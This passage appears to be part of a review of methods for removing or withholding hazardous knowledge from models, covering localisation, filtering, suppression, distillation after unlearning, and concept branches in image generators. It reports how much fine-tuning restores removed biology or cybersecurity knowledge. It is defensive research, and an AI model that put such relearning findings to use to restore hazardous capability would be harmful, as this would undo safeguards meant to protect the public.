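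Their largest model had 0.7 billion weights, and they routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After a short repair and 20 steps of retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, so this is better evidence that the knowledge was in the reserved region than that it would be hard to restore.

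Deleting a region of a model's representation is harmless only if nothing else depends on it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that compresses colours into four or five numbers. They trained it to represent red along the first number, using labels for fewer than 0.1 per cent of the examples. Deleting that number in the four-number version destroyed both red and cyan. When they added a penalty that kept other colours away from the first number, deletion removed red and left cyan intact.

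Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, take a similar precaution in language models. They reserve a small part of every layer, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Text labelled as about the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights. Some of the text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

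They measured absorption with a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. The lasting effect was therefore equivalent to training on less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. This share fell as models grew, but the models tested ranged only from 8 to 64 million weights.

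The largest model had 254 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. After localisation, restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text. It took 13 million after RMU, 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation was therefore as hard to undo as strict filtering, and it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects.

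Part of that resistance comes from the model being slightly worse in general. The researchers compared it with a biology-filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good at other subjects. The two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

Shilov and colleagues measure the loss of knowledge their model was meant to keep in terms of computing. A normally trained model could have matched their model's general knowledge with about 5 per cent less computing, and its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects with 38 per cent less. For those subjects, the figure was 7 per cent with the biology filter and 67 per cent with the strict one.

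One training run also produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without, and a company could keep the first for trusted users. With strict masking, though, the first model is poor at biology, and an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 85 per cent less computing. Looser masking makes the first model much better at biology and still allows strong removal.

### Comparing relearning costs across studies

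In DETER's tests, about 100,000 tokens undid filtering in the largest model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind the unfiltered one after about 300 million tokens. The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that plain filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was over a hundred times as strong as filtering with suppression in DETER.

Glarou and Jaggi counted the fine-tuning tokens a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested the *Deep Ignorance* models on exam questions. Predicting papers is partly a matter of style, which a model can learn quickly. In DETER's tests, the filtered model with 521 million weights caught up on PubMed text after 0.12 million tokens. But its loss on medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterward.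 The fine-tuning had taught the model to predict medical papers without making it better at answering medical questions.

The subjects and models also differ. Medicine appears throughout the web, so a filter misses more of it than of a narrow field such as hazardous biology. The *Deep Ignorance* models had nearly seven times as many weights as the largest DETER model and trained on about 26 times as much text. Size itself matters because a model that is better at everything else needs less text to relearn what it lacks, as Marosi and Antal found.

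Figures aren't necessarily comparable even when they use the same measure. As in DETER's tests, Shilov and colleagues counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict text as well as an unfiltered one. Their model was close in size to the second smallest in DETER's tests but needed about 700 times as many tokens. A likely reason is that their unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of text they used in the test, Wikipedia articles about biology, which made it hard to match. In DETER's tests, the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, while the attacker trained on PubMed papers and the test also used PubMed papers, which gave the attacker an advantage. Shilov and colleagues also took larger training steps. Each used 260,000 biology tokens, more than Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo filtering completely.

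Filtering can be judged by comparing the amount of text needed to undo it with the amount of relevant text in the original data. The Wikipedia data held about 137 million biology tokens, and undoing the biology filter took roughly 60 per cent of that amount. In DETER's largest test, the proportion was about one ten-thousandth, counting only the most medical documents. Relative to the effort of teaching the subject afresh, filtering therefore did very well on the Wikipedia data and very badly in DETER's test.

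Ratios within a study are more reliable, but they depend on what the researchers compared. RMU looks weaker than filtering in the Wikipedia experiment and slightly stronger in the DETER experiment. The results are consistent because Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a model that had learned the subject, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to one that had already lost most of that knowledge through filtering.

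### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) study models that have already learned the unwanted subject. They pretrained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-word probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

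The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. So a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a subject and still have the subject in its weights. Testing outputs alone can't establish that an unlearned model is the same as one whose training data never included the concept.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning a subject first and then distilling the result into a new network, which mostly does not acquire knowledge that no longer affects the old network's outputs. The unlearning therefore has to work well at the level of outputs. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic model still got 6.8 per cent of the unwanted problems right and only 62 per cent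 of the others. The network distilled from it resisted relearning less than one distilled from a model that got 1.3 per cent of the unwanted problems and 80 per cent of the others right.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it has regained 95 per cent of the retained ability or has gone through the pretraining text once. More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair.

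At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. But Lee and colleagues measure computing in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the unlearned model. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the computing per step when both models are the same size, so the saving could disappear. The developer has also already used computing on the first pretraining. The saving in labels is more certain, because the method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, while a filter has to classify all of it.

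The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was Google's Gemma 2, with two billion weights. They used the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They shrank the model's weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. Under seven kinds of attack, the model then relearned the hazardous subjects more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its score on a general exam was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation. The evidence that distillation can match filtering therefore comes from much smaller models.

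### Separating concepts in an image generator

A harmful picture usually contains a lot that is harmless. A photograph of a rifle lying on sand can also teach an image generator about shadows, textures and camera angles, and filtering out the photograph loses all of this. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep this harmless information.

A language model first splits the caption of each restricted image in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". The generator's attention layers have separate branches, each with its own weights. A restricted branch receives the name of the object, a shared branch receives the rest, and the layer adds both results to the representation x of the image:

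x_new = x + Δx_shared + Δx_restricted

The shared branch also trains on ordinary images, so what it learns from restricted ones is available for everything else. After training, the developer deletes the restricted branch.

The first test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It allowed 131 classes, nearly all dogs and their relatives, and restricted the other 869. In the version built on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a model trained on everything produced the requested restricted class 67 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on allowed images did so 2 per cent of the time. With the restricted branch deleted, the figure was 0 per cent. UCE, the best overall of the erasure methods compared, reached 7 per cent and produced worse pictures of dogs.

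The model had also learned from the restricted images. When prompted for dogs made of materials such as bronze or moss, which were rare in the allowed images, it closed more than half of the gap between the model trained only on allowed images and the one trained on everything.

A larger test used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. The researchers restricted 11 categories, including weapons, children and some harmless subjects. Together, the 11 categories covered about 38 per cent of the images.

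| Model | Restricted concept appears when requested | Score for following allowed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| Trained only on allowed images | 5.9% | 79.3 |
| Restricted branch deleted | 13.3% | 82.3 |

Deleting the branch preserved about 60 per cent of the quality that filtering lost, but restricted concepts appeared more than twice as often as with filtering. That trade-off would be reasonable for copyrighted characters but poor for the most serious harms.

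These tests measure what the generator draws, not how quickly fine-tuning restores a deleted concept. The text encoder also stayed frozen, as in Creţu and colleagues' experiments, where 200 pictures were enough to teach a generator a new character. Reconnecting the word "rifle" to images of rifles may not take many more pictures than that. The model had about 416 million weights, less than half as many as Stable Diffusion's U-Net and text encoder together.

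### Weights that never formed around the concept

Ordinary unlearning starts with a network that has already learned to use a concept, and usually changes its weights only a little. Suppression and localisation keep most of the network from ever learning to use the concept, and distillation rebuilds the network without it. Fine-tuning takes longer to undo these three methods, probably because it has to build features that it could reuse after ordinary unlearning.

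Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested whether timing matters by adding their branches to a finished generator and retraining it on all the original data. With the restricted branch deleted, this model no longer drew restricted classes on request. But its pictures still covered 54 per cent of the variety in real restricted images, compared with 22 per cent when the branches were present from the start.

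However, suppression that began 60 per cent of the way through pretraining was harder to undo than suppression from the start, at all three model sizes where Glarou and Jaggi compared them. In the largest of these models, recovery took 16 times as much text as with filtering alone when suppression started late, and 13.5 times as much when it started early, but the late start did more harm to the model's performance in biology. All these models had trained on filtered text from the beginning, so these results don't show that a developer can let a model learn a subject fully and suppress it later.

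These results support the claim that safety should come before or during pretraining, but they also show that a model can train on harmful data without keeping everything it learns from them. Suppression and localisation require the developer to choose the unwanted subject before pretraining ends. Distillation is the best counterexample to the argument against downstream safety because it lets the developer choose the subject afterwards. It starts from a finished model that encodes the concept and, at least in small models, produces one that is about as hard to retrain on the concept as a filtered model. But it takes nearly as much compute as pretraining again, and it replaces the encoder, so it doesn't help a developer who has to keep the encoder frozen.
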